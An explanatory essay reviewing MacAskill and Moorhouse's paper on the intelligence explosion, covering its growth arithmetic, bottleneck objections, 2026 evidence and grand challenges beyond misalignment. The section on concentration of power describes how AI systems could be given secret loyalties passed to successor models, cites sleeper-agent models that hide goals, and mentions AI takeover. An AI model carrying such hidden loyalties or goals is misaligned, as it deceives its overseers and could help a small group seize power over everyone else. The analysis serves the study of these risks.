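# MacAskill and Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion": the argument and its grand challenges

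## What the paper argues and what it means by a grand challenge

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is about how the world could change once AI can do the work of human researchers, and what people should do before then. Forethought, a small research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published it on 11 March 2025. MacAskill is one of Forethought's founders, and Moorhouse is a researcher there. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced MacAskill as an Oxford philosopher and a founding figure of effective altruism, a movement that asks how people can do the most good with limited money and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that the paper "sets the high-level agenda" for Forethought's work, and pointed readers to the parts that go beyond the usual worries about advanced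 AI. In June 2025 MacAskill posted a 61-page version on the preprint server arXiv.

### The all-or-nothing view and the four premises

Many people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field) think the future depends only on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. On this view, either developers fail and misaligned AI systems permanently take control away from humans (an AI takeover), or they succeed and people use aligned superintelligence to solve every other problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "all or nothing" view and cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Beth Barnes for it. The view implies that people should work on alignment now and leave other problems for later.

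Their case against it comes down to four premises:

1. AI will become able to substitute for human researchers, probably within two decades and possibly much sooner.
2. Technological progress will then speed up about tenfold, so that a century of it fits into roughly ten years.
3. Progress at that pace will bring many grand challenges, which are developments whose handling significantly changes how valuable the future is. AI takeover is one of them.
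4. Deferral, which means leaving a problem until aligned superintelligence can solve it (the authors say "punting"), will not work for all of these challenges.

They conclude that people should start preparing now, and for more than misalignment.

Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view can accept everything here except the claim about deferral, so the disagreement is mostly about that claim. The forecasts about speed assume a default path on which companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse's stated confidence also varies. They rate a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not" in one passage and "likely" in another, while Forethought's newsletter summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls it "what we should expect to see". They forecast that AI will match the best humans at research "within the coming years" in the PDF,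 but "within the coming decade or two" in the web version. The conclusion does not need the bolder wording, because if much of the preparation takes few resources, as they believe, a serious chance of such an acceleration is enough to justify it.

Greg Colbourn raised another objection in reply to the forum announcement, arguing that takeover takes priority over every other challenge because nobody has shown that aligning superintelligence is possible. He put the chance of takeover at about 90% and called for a global moratorium. Moorhouse answered that a mission-ending risk does not automatically deserve all the effort. A car crash on the way to the ceremony would ruin a wedding, he argued, but couples do not spend their whole budget on car safety. He also compared someone who thinks takeover is 60% likely with someone who thinks it is 1% likely. If extra effort is equally productive everywhere,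 work against takeover is 60 times as important for the first person as for the second, but work on everything else is still 40/99, or about 0.4 times, as important.

Colbourn objected that car crashes are rare, whereas the evidence suggests takeover is not. Colbourn puts the chance of takeover at 90%, and at that figure the same calculation gives 10/99, so the other work keeps about a tenth of its importance. It loses even that if the only way to avoid takeover is never to build superintelligence, because most of the other challenges would then not arise. The paper's broad agenda therefore makes sense only if there is a fair chance of getting superintelligence without takeover. Moorhouse thinks humanity will probably avoid a full takeover, and conceded that the paper could have said more about the option of pausing.

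### Three explosions

Moorhouse describes the intelligence explosion of the title as a very rapid and sustained rise in the collective capabilities of AI systems. This includes the capabilities of a million copies of a competent system as well as those of a single brilliant one. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the total as *AI research effort*, the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much as all the research thinking that AI does. *Parity* is when AI research effort equals the research effort of all human researchers, of whom there are roughly ten million.

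An intelligence explosion may or may not involve a *software feedback loop*, in which AI improves AI software so productively that progress accelerates without more hardware. In a LessWrong discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse suggested testing for this by asking whether, once AI has automated AI research, doubling the thinking more than doubles the output. Most inventions fail such a test. The paper gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which must have helped Xerox's staff design the next photocopier slightly faster, but the effect then died out. The paper's argument does not depend on this loop. Moorhouse wrote that even if AI never became smarter than a human researcher, the amount of AI research effort would grow much faster than the amount of human effort.

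A *technology explosion* is a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, driven by AI research effort. In the paper, "technological progress" includes scientific discoveries and other intellectual advances, such as a new theory of justice, as well as machines. An *industrial explosion* is rapid, sustained growth of physical production once AI and robots can replace human labour. Until now, a shortage of workers has eventually limited how much production can grow by adding machines, but factories built and staffed by robots would not have that limit. The industrial explosion would start more gradually than the technology explosion, because humans would have to help build the first capable robots. It would then feed back into AI by supplying more chips and power. Most of the grand challenges could arise from a technology explosion alone.

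### A century squeezed into ten years

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the pace by imagining that everything people discovered, invented and thought up between 1925 and 2025, from penicillin and the transistor to game theory and second-wave feminism, was squeezed into the ten years after 1925. In this compressed decade, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty countries become independent within a year. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima about three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, in reality a thirteen-day nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide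 how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had only twenty-four hours to decide, they would have taken a different course, "filled with far more risks". This is one person's judgement about a hypothetical, though he was well placed to make it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology can accelerate while people do not, rather than about speed alone. If every process in history ran ten times faster, including thinking and negotiating, the same events would happen sooner. But if only technology sped up, the effect would be the same as slowing people down. To illustrate this, they imagine technology advancing at its historical rate from 1925 to 2025 while everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of normal waking time. People would have less time to understand each development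 and more pressure to act on it.

Institutions work to their own fixed schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its Phase 3 trial results. A rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance may have contributed to the delay. Research would speed up unevenly too, with mathematics and computer science advancing faster than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that AI advisers could help decision-makers a good deal. They do not claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress, only that it would bring its own difficulties.

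The two pictures do not quite match, because in the 31-hour missile crisis political events speed up and only human thinking stays slow. If diplomacy also stayed at its human pace, the crisis would still last thirteen days, and about four months' worth of new technology would arrive during it. How dangerous that would be depends on whether the technology sets the deadline for decisions, as a missile with a short flight time does and a new drug does not. The waking-hours picture is the better guide to the argument, while the 31-hour crisis illustrates the cases in which weapons or rivals force people to act faster.

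### The definition of a grand challenge

In the main text a grand challenge is a "fork in the road of human progress". A footnote gives the exact definition. A development is a grand challenge if the choices people make about it shift the expected value of all life that began on Earth by 0.1% or more, on a scale that runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation whose members all have perfect moral motivation and cooperate to bring about the best outcome. In symbols, where EV is expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) and V is value:

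EV(handled one way) − EV(handled another way) ≥ 0.001 × [V(best civilisation) − V(extinction)]

The probabilities are those that an idealised observer would assign on the evidence available at the time. The values come from the correct theory of value or, if there is none, from the theory people would prefer on reflection. Because the formula measures the difference between two ways of handling a development, missing a great opportunity counts as much as failing to avert a disaster. The definition doesn't specify whether to compare the best feasible handling with the worst or with the most likely, so a development could count as a grand challenge under one comparison but not the other.

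The nearest established concept is existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". MacAskill and Moorhouse say their concept of a grand challenge is broader in three ways. First, it includes modest losses as well as drastic ones. Second, it considers how probable good outcomes are, whereas Ord's considers whether they remain possible. Under a stable global dictatorship that a revolution could overthrow but almost certainly will not, humanity keeps its potential but loses most of its expected value. Third, it does not assume that the distant future matters, since someone who cares only about the next few decades can apply the same test to those decades.

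The contrast between possibility and probability may be weaker than it looks. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) surveyed ways of defining the worst outcomes, including extinction, loss of expected value and loss of potential. Greaves suggests, without claiming a conclusive argument, that on the best understanding of "potential", the definitions based on lost potential and lost expected value are equivalent. If so, the near-hopeless dictatorship is also an existential catastrophe, and the two concepts differ mainly in the size of the loss.

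### Two test cases

The paper's own example of a modest loss is a technology that might enable a totalitarian regime to seize 1% of all resources permanently. This would not be an existential catastrophe, because the regime would not control the other 99%. Whether it is a grand challenge depends on how much decisions about the technology could change the probability of a seizure, and on how well others would have used the resources. Assume that value is proportional to resources and that the regime's share is worth nothing. If others would have used that share ideally, a certain seizure loses 1% of the scale, which is ten times the 0.1% threshold, so decisions about the technology must change the probability by at least 10 percentage points. If others would have used the share half as well as possible, the required change is 20 points. If they would have used it less than a tenth as well,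 even a certain seizure would be below the threshold. If the regime filled its territory with suffering, its share would be worth less than nothing, so a smaller change in probability would be enough.

Suppose a disaster wipes out ten years' worth of value, after which the world recovers completely. It is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential survives. Assume that good decisions would certainly have prevented it, that the lost years would have been ideal, and that every year counts equally. For someone who values only the next thirty years, the loss is a third of everything that matters. For someone who values the next 10,000 years, it is 0.1%, exactly the threshold for a grand challenge. For someone who values the next million, it is 0.001%, so the disaster is not a grand challenge, however many people it kills.

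Whether the recoverable disaster counts as a grand challenge therefore depends almost entirely on how one values the long-term future. That hardly matters for the regime, since 1% a year is 1% over any period, unless the resources are in star systems that nobody will reach for centuries. So the definition is neutral about time, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say, but people with different time horizons will use it to draw up different lists of grand challenges.

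Other ethical disagreements change the size of the gap between extinction and an ideal civilisation. Greaves points out that people disagree about how bad early extinction would be. Some, for instance, give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness. On an extreme version of that view, an ideal civilisation may be only slightly better than extinction, so 0.1% of the gap would be so small that trivial matters could meet the threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse attach no figure to any particular challenge in the body of the paper. Since nobody can yet measure challenges against the threshold, it is best read as a statement of how serious a matter has to be.

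If few possible futures fall between near-perfect and worthless, existential risks are almost the only developments that can change expected value by much, and the wider category of grand challenges adds little. MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) address this possibility in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which argues against Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, describes a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Altruists following Maxipok would favour this government, even though it would lower expected value from 0.99 to 0.95 of what it could be.

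MacAskill and Assadi expect middling futures because different groups will probably control different shares of resources and differ in how well they use them. They add that anyone unsure whether futures divide so sharply should average over the possibilities, which puts some probability in the middle. That is right, but it leaves open how much probability belongs there. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* replied that Maxipok may still be a useful rule of thumb even if it is false as a strict rule.

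Modest losses also have to last to matter in the long run. They could last through *lock-in*, in which particular values or rulers become so entrenched that they persist for an extremely long time. Forethought's summary puts lock-in or some similarly persistent effect in the coming century at least as likely as extinction, partly because AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and restoring their original goals from backups. The summary also gives a reason to be careful with the phrase "fully recovers". A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure twenty more, and still be in charge when the technology for permanent rule arrives. Cities and incomes can therefore return to normal after a disaster even if it permanently changes who holds power and what they value.

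## The argument for a century of progress in ten years

The forecast of a tenfold speed-up is based on a comparison of growth rates. Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year. AI research effort grows much faster, so soon after the two became equal, AI would do nearly all the thinking in research, and total effort would grow at the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse use that growth in a standard economic model of invention to calculate how far technology would advance in ten years.

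### How fast AI research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth rate of AI research effort from two trends. The first is the falling cost of running a model of fixed ability. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years, or roughly 10x a year. The second is the growth of the hardware available for running models, at about 2.5x a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of copies of an equally able model to grow 25x a year. They treat research effort as proportional to the number of copies, and consider 25x a low estimate because developers could use the same gains to run smarter models instead.

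The paper describes AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort. That figure compares annual percentage increases, which are 2,400% (25x) for AI and 4% for humans. Percentages exaggerate the gap between quantities that compound. AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles once in nearly 18 years, so the ratio is about 80 when measured in doublings.

The 10x figure is open to doubt because it comes from prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers compete. The 2.5x growth in hardware already includes better chips. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly Google DeepMind researchers, cite price falls of 5x to 13x a year but attribute about 3x to more efficient algorithms, an estimate they call conservative. With 3x in place of 10x, AI research effort would grow 7.5x a year.

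### Reaching parity and going beyond it

This growth has little effect on total research while AI effort is a small fraction of human effort. But at 25x a year, AI effort would grow from 1% of human effort to 100% in about 17 months, and at 5x a year it would take just under three years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity will probably come within two decades. As evidence, they note that GPT-4 scored barely above chance on a test of PhD-level science questions, and that the best models beat PhD-level experts on it 18 months later. The length of machine-learning tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated this trend to month-long tasks within three to six years. They also expect at least one more leap in algorithms and computing power as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 before electricity supply and other limits stop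 the scaling. They acknowledge that test problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real researchers have to choose directions and often wait days for results.

They offer two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, training runs stop growing, algorithms improve 2.5x a year and hardware for running models grows 2x a year, so AI research effort grows 5x a year, or 10^7 over the decade. In the aggressive one, training runs keep growing and AI speeds up its own improvement, so effort grows 25x a year, or 10^14 over the decade. A later passage gives the low end as ten billion-fold (10^10), a thousand times the 10^7 in the paper's table. The calculations below use 10^7.

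### From research effort to technology

The model of invention is one equation:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, measured by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the starting speed.

The exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, an effect called "fishing out". With β = 2.4, each doubling of technology cuts the growth from a given research effort by a factor of about five. Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective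 number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant.

If research effort grows 4% a year, the level of technology, A, grows 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. Over a century, that growth multiplies A by about 3.5, so a century of progress in a decade means the same increase in ten years.

Setting A and S to 1 at the start, the equation has an exact solution:

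A^2.4 = 1 + 2.4 × 0.0125 × (the sum of S^0.75 over time)

In the conservative scenario, S rises smoothly to 10^7 and the sum is about 147,000. A^2.4 is then about 4,400, so A is about 33, a gain that would take 280 years at 1.25% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a rise of about 50x, or more than 300 years. They may have used a cruder calculation that moves one year at a time and uses the research effort at the end of each year, which gives about 49x. The aggressive scenario gives about 660 years.

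The paper also understates how much research effort must grow to produce a century of progress in ten years. It gives a rise of 600-fold or more, with effort roughly doubling every year, but the 600-fold figure holds only if effort jumps about 21-fold on the first day. If effort grows smoothly, a thousandfold rise yields only about 80 years of progress, and a full century requires a rise of about 2,700-fold. The rise in the conservative scenario is more than 3,000 times that, so the error hardly matters unless something other than thinking holds research back.

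### Experiments, equipment and other bottlenecks

Research also needs laboratories, machines, trials and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this in a footnote by replacing S with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending in American data. Even if P never grows, technology still improves by a factor of about 8.5 in the conservative scenario, which is 170 years of progress. The exponent on C would have to be below about 0.49 for progress to fall short of a century.

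That formula is generous because it lets extra thinking make up for missing equipment without limit. In another footnote, which credits the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume more harshly that AI researchers would first take on the work that is easiest to divide, leaving tasks that have to happen one after another. Progress would then rise only with the logarithm of research effort. After a 10^7-fold increase in effort, technology would grow about 13 times as fast as at the start, and they concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than they suggest, because 13x is the speed at the end of the decade. The average over the ten years is about 7x, which gives about 70 years of progress. Including the fishing-out effect, which this version omits, would lower the figure further.

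| Assumption about research | Conservative (10^7) | Aggressive (10^14) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone drives progress | 280 years | 660 years |
| Thinking has a 0.7 share, equipment fixed | 170 years | 430 years |
| Progress rises with the logarithm of effort | 70 years | 130 years |

Trammell (2026) has since developed the idea in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell argues that existing tools limit how many researchers can do useful work at once. However many engineers join a robot factory, for example, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes. Better tools raise the limit, so it matters whether they improve as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, which economists have barely studied. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual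 evidence incomplete, especially on timing.

Strict bottlenecks would cut the estimate more sharply. If a tenth of research work cannot go any faster, even infinitely fast AI speeds up the whole by no more than ten times. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses this arithmetic to explain why Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a century of biological progress in five to ten years rather than five to ten months. If the fixed part is a fifth, the limit is five times, or 50 years of progress in a decade. The fixed part will differ between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones writes that how much AI can accelerate a field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of such bottlenecks.

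One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. They weaken this point in a footnote, where they note that a sector that becomes far more productive can shrink as a share of the economy and so add less to total productivity.

A better reply is that people would change how they do experiments. With AI making research effort so abundant, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of work on designing one experiment and analysing its results. Scientists could reuse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations, and investors would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories and later for robots to run them. AI systems would also have advantages that no number of extra human researchers would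 bring, such as expertise in many fields at once.

These replies make a complete standstill in laboratory science unlikely, but they don't show that the average would reach tenfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that even AI that is superhuman in every domain may not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They also note that economists have tested these growth models only on rates of a few percent a year. A decade in which research effort grows ten million-fold is far outside that range. The conservative scenario therefore supports calling a century of progress in ten years "plausible" better than it supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's "likely".

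### Feedback loops in software and industry

The software feedback loop would make all this faster, but none of the conservative figures depend on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give it roughly even odds of producing accelerating progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the case for it at greater length. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort brings more than one doubling in software quality, and Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If such returns lasted and nothing else slowed the research, fully automated AI research would reach ten times its starting pace in about a year and a half. In two of the three areas, though, the range of uncertainty extends below one, in which case progress would slow down.

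Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can match a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's model, AI must keep learning new kinds of research task and becoming more efficient to run, because neither improvement can replace the other. Progress took off in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was usually the limiting factor. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so 49% may be too high. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that the time needed for each round of improvement matters as much as the size of the gain. If each round takes at least some minimum time, growth may settle into a very fast exponential instead of accelerating without limit.

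MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for an industrial explosion by supposing that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and can replace a manual worker who earns $50,000 a year. Because the robot works almost around the clock, it does the work of about five people, worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, repairs and other costs, it pays for itself in under six months, so owners who reinvested everything could double their stock of robots about twice a year. This calculation assumes that the robot is already as capable as the worker and that wages stay the same. If competition from robots cut the value of the work by four-fifths, the robot would take four years to pay for itself.

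### Fodor's objections and Moorhouse's reply

In 2025, James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, criticised the growth figures for comparing unlike quantities. He argued that they adjust the AI side for better hardware and methods but simply count the human researchers, who also get better tools every year. He is right, and this is another reason to distrust the figure of 600, but it only slightly weakens the main argument. If better tools made each human researcher 10% more productive every year, human effort would still grow far more slowly than the 5x of the conservative scenario.

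Fodor has more basic doubts about extrapolating the trends behind the 25x figure. The trends support one another, so if algorithms stopped improving, investors might also stop buying hardware. Many technologies improve quickly and then slow down, and Fodor thought AI might already be doing so, citing OpenAI's expensive and underwhelming GPT-4.5. Moorhouse agreed that the model was disappointing and that very early dates for human-level AI looked less likely than before. But he replied that the trends had already lasted through many orders of magnitude, so it was reasonable to expect them to continue for some unknown distance.

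Fodor objected that high scores on coding problems and science quizzes are weak evidence for parity in research, partly because models may have seen similar questions in training. Fodor also expected adoption to take decades and cited a Danish survey of 11 occupations in which AI had changed earnings and working hours by less than 1%. Moorhouse accepted that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness, noting that if AI speeds up a fifth of a researcher's work a thousandfold, the researcher becomes at most 25% faster.

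Moorhouse put the chance of a software-only explosion at about 40%, and thought it unlikely that technology as a whole would be advancing ten times faster by 2030. He described the main claim, that AI could greatly accelerate technological progress after parity, as "plausible, though not overwhelmingly likely". His view is more cautious than the paper's, and closer to what its bottleneck calculations support.

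### What 2026 shows

AI has improved faster since then than either of them suggested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report new measurements from METR, the non-profit behind the seven-month figure that MacAskill and Moorhouse cited. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise each year compared with about 3.3-fold under the old trend. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the trend holds, they will reach a working month in about nine months, slightly ahead of the paper's range of three to six years.

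The same tests also support part of Fodor's objection about benchmarks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks resemble the part of research that involves deciding what is worth doing.

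AI has made the most progress in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results includes a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, can become infinite in finite time. It also includes a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Fodor had known of no case in which language models significantly accelerated any part of scientific research, an objection that no longer holds. The results fit the paper's forecast that fields which need no experiments would speed up first, but they provide little evidence about how quickly other fields will follow.

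AI research is the best-documented test of acceleration. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how such automation affects the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the change. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

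Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. But even if AI caused the whole doubling, under a strict bottleneck this implies only that at most half of AI research cannot be sped up. A tenfold gain requires that share to be a tenth or less, which will probably be harder to achieve in other fields because AI research is mostly digital.

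Progress has also come from a different source than the paper projected. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that a "GPT-6" would take about 10^29 operations to train if training runs kept growing at their historical rate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. The projection was for OpenAI, but differences between two leading companies are unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. This makes the conservative scenario, which assumes that AI keeps improving after training runs stop growing, more credible. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage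 of chips could still slow the discovery of better algorithms.

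## The challenges the paper names beyond misalignment

MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI takeover first among the grand challenges. They think it deserves more attention than it gets, but leave it to other work that covers it in depth. Most of the other challenges would arise even if developers aligned every system perfectly, because they come from what people do with new technology. Typically the technology removes something that limited people before, such as the cost of building a weapon or a ruler's need for willing soldiers.

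### Destructive technologies

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an engineered pathogen could be far worse than the Black Death, which killed between a third and half of all Europeans, and that without strong defences a single release could kill most people on Earth. Few people now have the skill and equipment to make such a pathogen, but faster progress in biology would make both easier to acquire, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads. The same progress would also help defenders, for example through ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, better protective equipment and earlier detection of outbreaks. Much therefore depends on whether these defences are in place before anyone can build such a weapon.

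MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. They allow 16 cubic centimetres per drone, so ten billion drones take up 160,000 cubic metres. Their example hangar measures 76 by 180 by 19 metres and holds about 260,000. But the drone they describe measures 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, which is 32 cubic centimetres, not 16. Ten billion of those need 320,000 cubic metres and would not fit, though one for each of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive would just about fill the hangar.

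Either way, a government could hide such a force in a few buildings. Using it would be harder, because a drone that small carries little energy. Something would have to bring it close to its target, and it would then have to find one person among billions and get past walls, nets and jamming. At the rate the world makes smartphones, a little over a billion a year, ten billion drones would take about eight years to produce, so a threat on this scale depends on the industrial explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that building a swarm currently costs much less than protecting against one. Smaller swarms could therefore favour attackers long before anyone could threaten the whole population.

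An industrial explosion could also enlarge nuclear arsenals. The destructive power of the world's explosives rose about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even a full exchange of today's weapons would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but they think one would be much more likely if arsenals grew by orders of magnitude. However, industrial capacity does not limit arsenals now. The nuclear powers have cut their stockpiles since the 1980s while their economies grew, so cheap production would matter mainly if a new arms race began.

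Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. Cells do something similar when they assemble proteins, so at least some forms of it are possible. A mature version could print medicines and computer chips from cheap raw materials, but it could also print weapons, including self-copying machines with no natural predators. Weapons programmes would no longer need the specialised factories and scarce materials that make them slow and visible today.

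New technology could also make governments readier to use the weapons they have. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can retaliate after an attack. A country with an effective missile defence could strike without fearing retaliation, and a rival that saw it building one might attack before the defence was ready. A leading power that expects a rival to overtake it has a similar reason to fight early.

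Missile defence is now a near-term example. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Tom Davidson and former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also consider whether planned US interceptors in orbit could undermine nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the US to build this capability but refrain from using it. Rivals may not want to rely on that restraint, and could respond with jamming, hacking or strikes on launch sites.

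### Concentration of power and lock-in

Even dictators depend on soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Automated armies and bureaucracies that obey one person would remove this check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out how a small group could use such systems to seize power, even in an established democracy.

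The simplest way to seize power with AI is to replace staff openly with AI that is loyal to the leader. Forethought imagines a government that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The head of an AI company could also order its AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later ones until some of them ran military equipment. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan a conventional coup. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

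Such a coup would be hard to undo because strikes and civil disobedience lose their force once AI does the work. The new ruler could also replace the allies who helped. Alignment alone does not protect against a coup, since an AI that faithfully serves a coup leader is doing what its user intends. But Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey leaders unconditionally by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. A robot soldier that reliably refused illegal orders would be a stronger check on a ruler than a human soldier, since nobody could bribe or frighten it.

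Rose Hadshar, another Forethought researcher, thinks extreme concentration of power could come without a coup. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of her view, elections, courts and the threat of strikes could formally remain while an elite with very capable AI works around them. That would be harder to resist than a coup, because there would be no single event that people could recognize as a seizure of power.

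Economic growth could concentrate power between countries as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model in which an economy's growth rate itself keeps rising, so that its size at time t is e^(t²). Country A is one time unit further along this curve than country B. The ratio of their sizes is then

e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

A is about 2.7 times as large as B at the start, 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the same head start would leave A 2.7 times as large for ever. B is never more than one time unit behind, but as growth speeds up, that delay puts B further behind in relative size.

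Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adds trade and copying, which the model leaves out. If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single bloc, so the leader must start with more than half of world output. The US has about a quarter, though Forethought thinks AI could raise its share to about 70%. Copying is the more serious obstacle, because followers can imitate what the leader had to discover, and American AI companies would want to sell their services to foreign factories. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

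Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, used simulations to study the same question for the research organisation RAND, with a leading and a following bloc. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within twenty years. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for the parameter for technological self-reinforcement. Sytsma drew its values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed that a technological lead reinforces itself. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps.

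Sytsma's results on timing are more useful. The follower could respond once the leader was five times richer. Even strong measures against the leader's chips and investment prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of runs with self-reinforcing technology, compared with 93% of the other runs. This suggests a head start is hard to reverse mainly if AI progress accelerates itself, and the evidence so far is inconclusive on whether it does.

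Whoever gained power could also keep it for longer than any past regime. Constitutions and scriptures last for centuries because people can copy them exactly, but they need human followers, who die, change their minds and reinterpret the text. A regime staffed by fresh copies of one loyal AI would not depend on such followers. AI-run surveillance and lie detection would help it find dissenters, and technology that shapes human preferences might let believers make their own and their children's convictions permanent. But an AI that never changed would meet situations its makers hadn't foreseen, and updating it to handle them might change its values.

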